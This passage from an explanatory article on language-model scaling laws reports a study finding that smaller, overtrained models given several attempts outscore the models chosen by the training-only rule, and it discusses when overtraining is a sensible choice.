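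loss = E + A × N^(−x) + B × D^(−y) + G × k^(−g)

With the second budget fixed, k is inversely proportional to N, so the last term rises with model size. The balance condition is then

x × A × N^(−x) = y × B × D^(−y) + g × G × k^(−g)

Having fewer attempts penalises large models just as overfitting does in the law for scarce data. The second approach predicts accuracy directly and allows for some questions being harder than others.

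Roberts and colleagues used 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters, trained on RefinedWeb with up to 2.56 × 10^19 operations each. They took 85 from the experiments of Porian's group and trained the other 21 themselves, on far more tokens per parameter. They tested the models on eight tasks, four of them synthetic. Both approaches put the optimum at much smaller models and much longer training than Hoffmann's rule does. When the group fitted the two approaches to only the 85 older models, the average errors in predicting the new ones were 2.8% and 8.4%.

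The table shows five of the tasks at the largest training budget and 2 × 10^9 operations per token position. The numbers of attempts follow from the 2Nk formula.

| Task | Best overtrained model | Model chosen by the training-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 49.9% (37 million parameters, 27 attempts) | 27.3% (455 million, 2 attempts) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37 million, 27 attempts) | 18.4% (901 million, 1 attempt) |
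| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million, 11 attempts) | 5.8% (901 million, 1 attempt) |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 1.4% (37 million, 27 attempts) | 0.3% (901 million, 1 attempt) |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.14% (149 million, 6 attempts) | 0.07% (611 million, 1 attempt) |

The overtrained model scored highest on all eight tasks. LAMBADA is the fairest comparison. By the 6ND rule, the 455-million-parameter model was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter and the 37-million-parameter model on about 3,100. The 901-million-parameter models were trained on only about five, so some of their disadvantage may come from too little training. On several tasks, all the scores are close to zero.

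The advantage remained after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). After one form of fine-tuning, the best overtrained model scored 66.8% on SciQ, a set of science questions, and the comparison model scored 57.6%. The recommended ratio fell somewhat, consistent with earlier findings that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

Pass@k gives full credit for a single correct attempt, which is realistic only if the user can tell which attempt is correct. Automatic tests make this easy for programs, but it is hard for most open questions. All the models are also small, and the group's recommendations for budgets up to 10^25 operations extrapolate over more than five powers of ten.

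### When overtraining is a mistake

A model is overtrained if it has trained on more tokens per parameter than is optimal when only training compute counts. This is different from overfitting, since an overtrained model that sees only fresh data can still improve with every batch. Many released models are overtrained on purpose. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters had about 290 tokens per parameter, and Google's Gemma with 7 billion had about 860, based on the sizes and token counts that Roberts and colleagues list.

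Such models are close to optimal when the compute for using them is counted along with the compute for training, so "overtrained" is not a criticism of them. It is a fair criticism when the developer wanted the lowest loss for a given training budget, or when the model will be used too little to save as much compute as the extra training took. In the example with 145 tokens per parameter, the smaller model saves compute overall only after it has served about 2.1 times as many tokens as the model that is optimal for training compute alone would have been trained on. A research model that its developers test a few times and then set aside will never serve that many.
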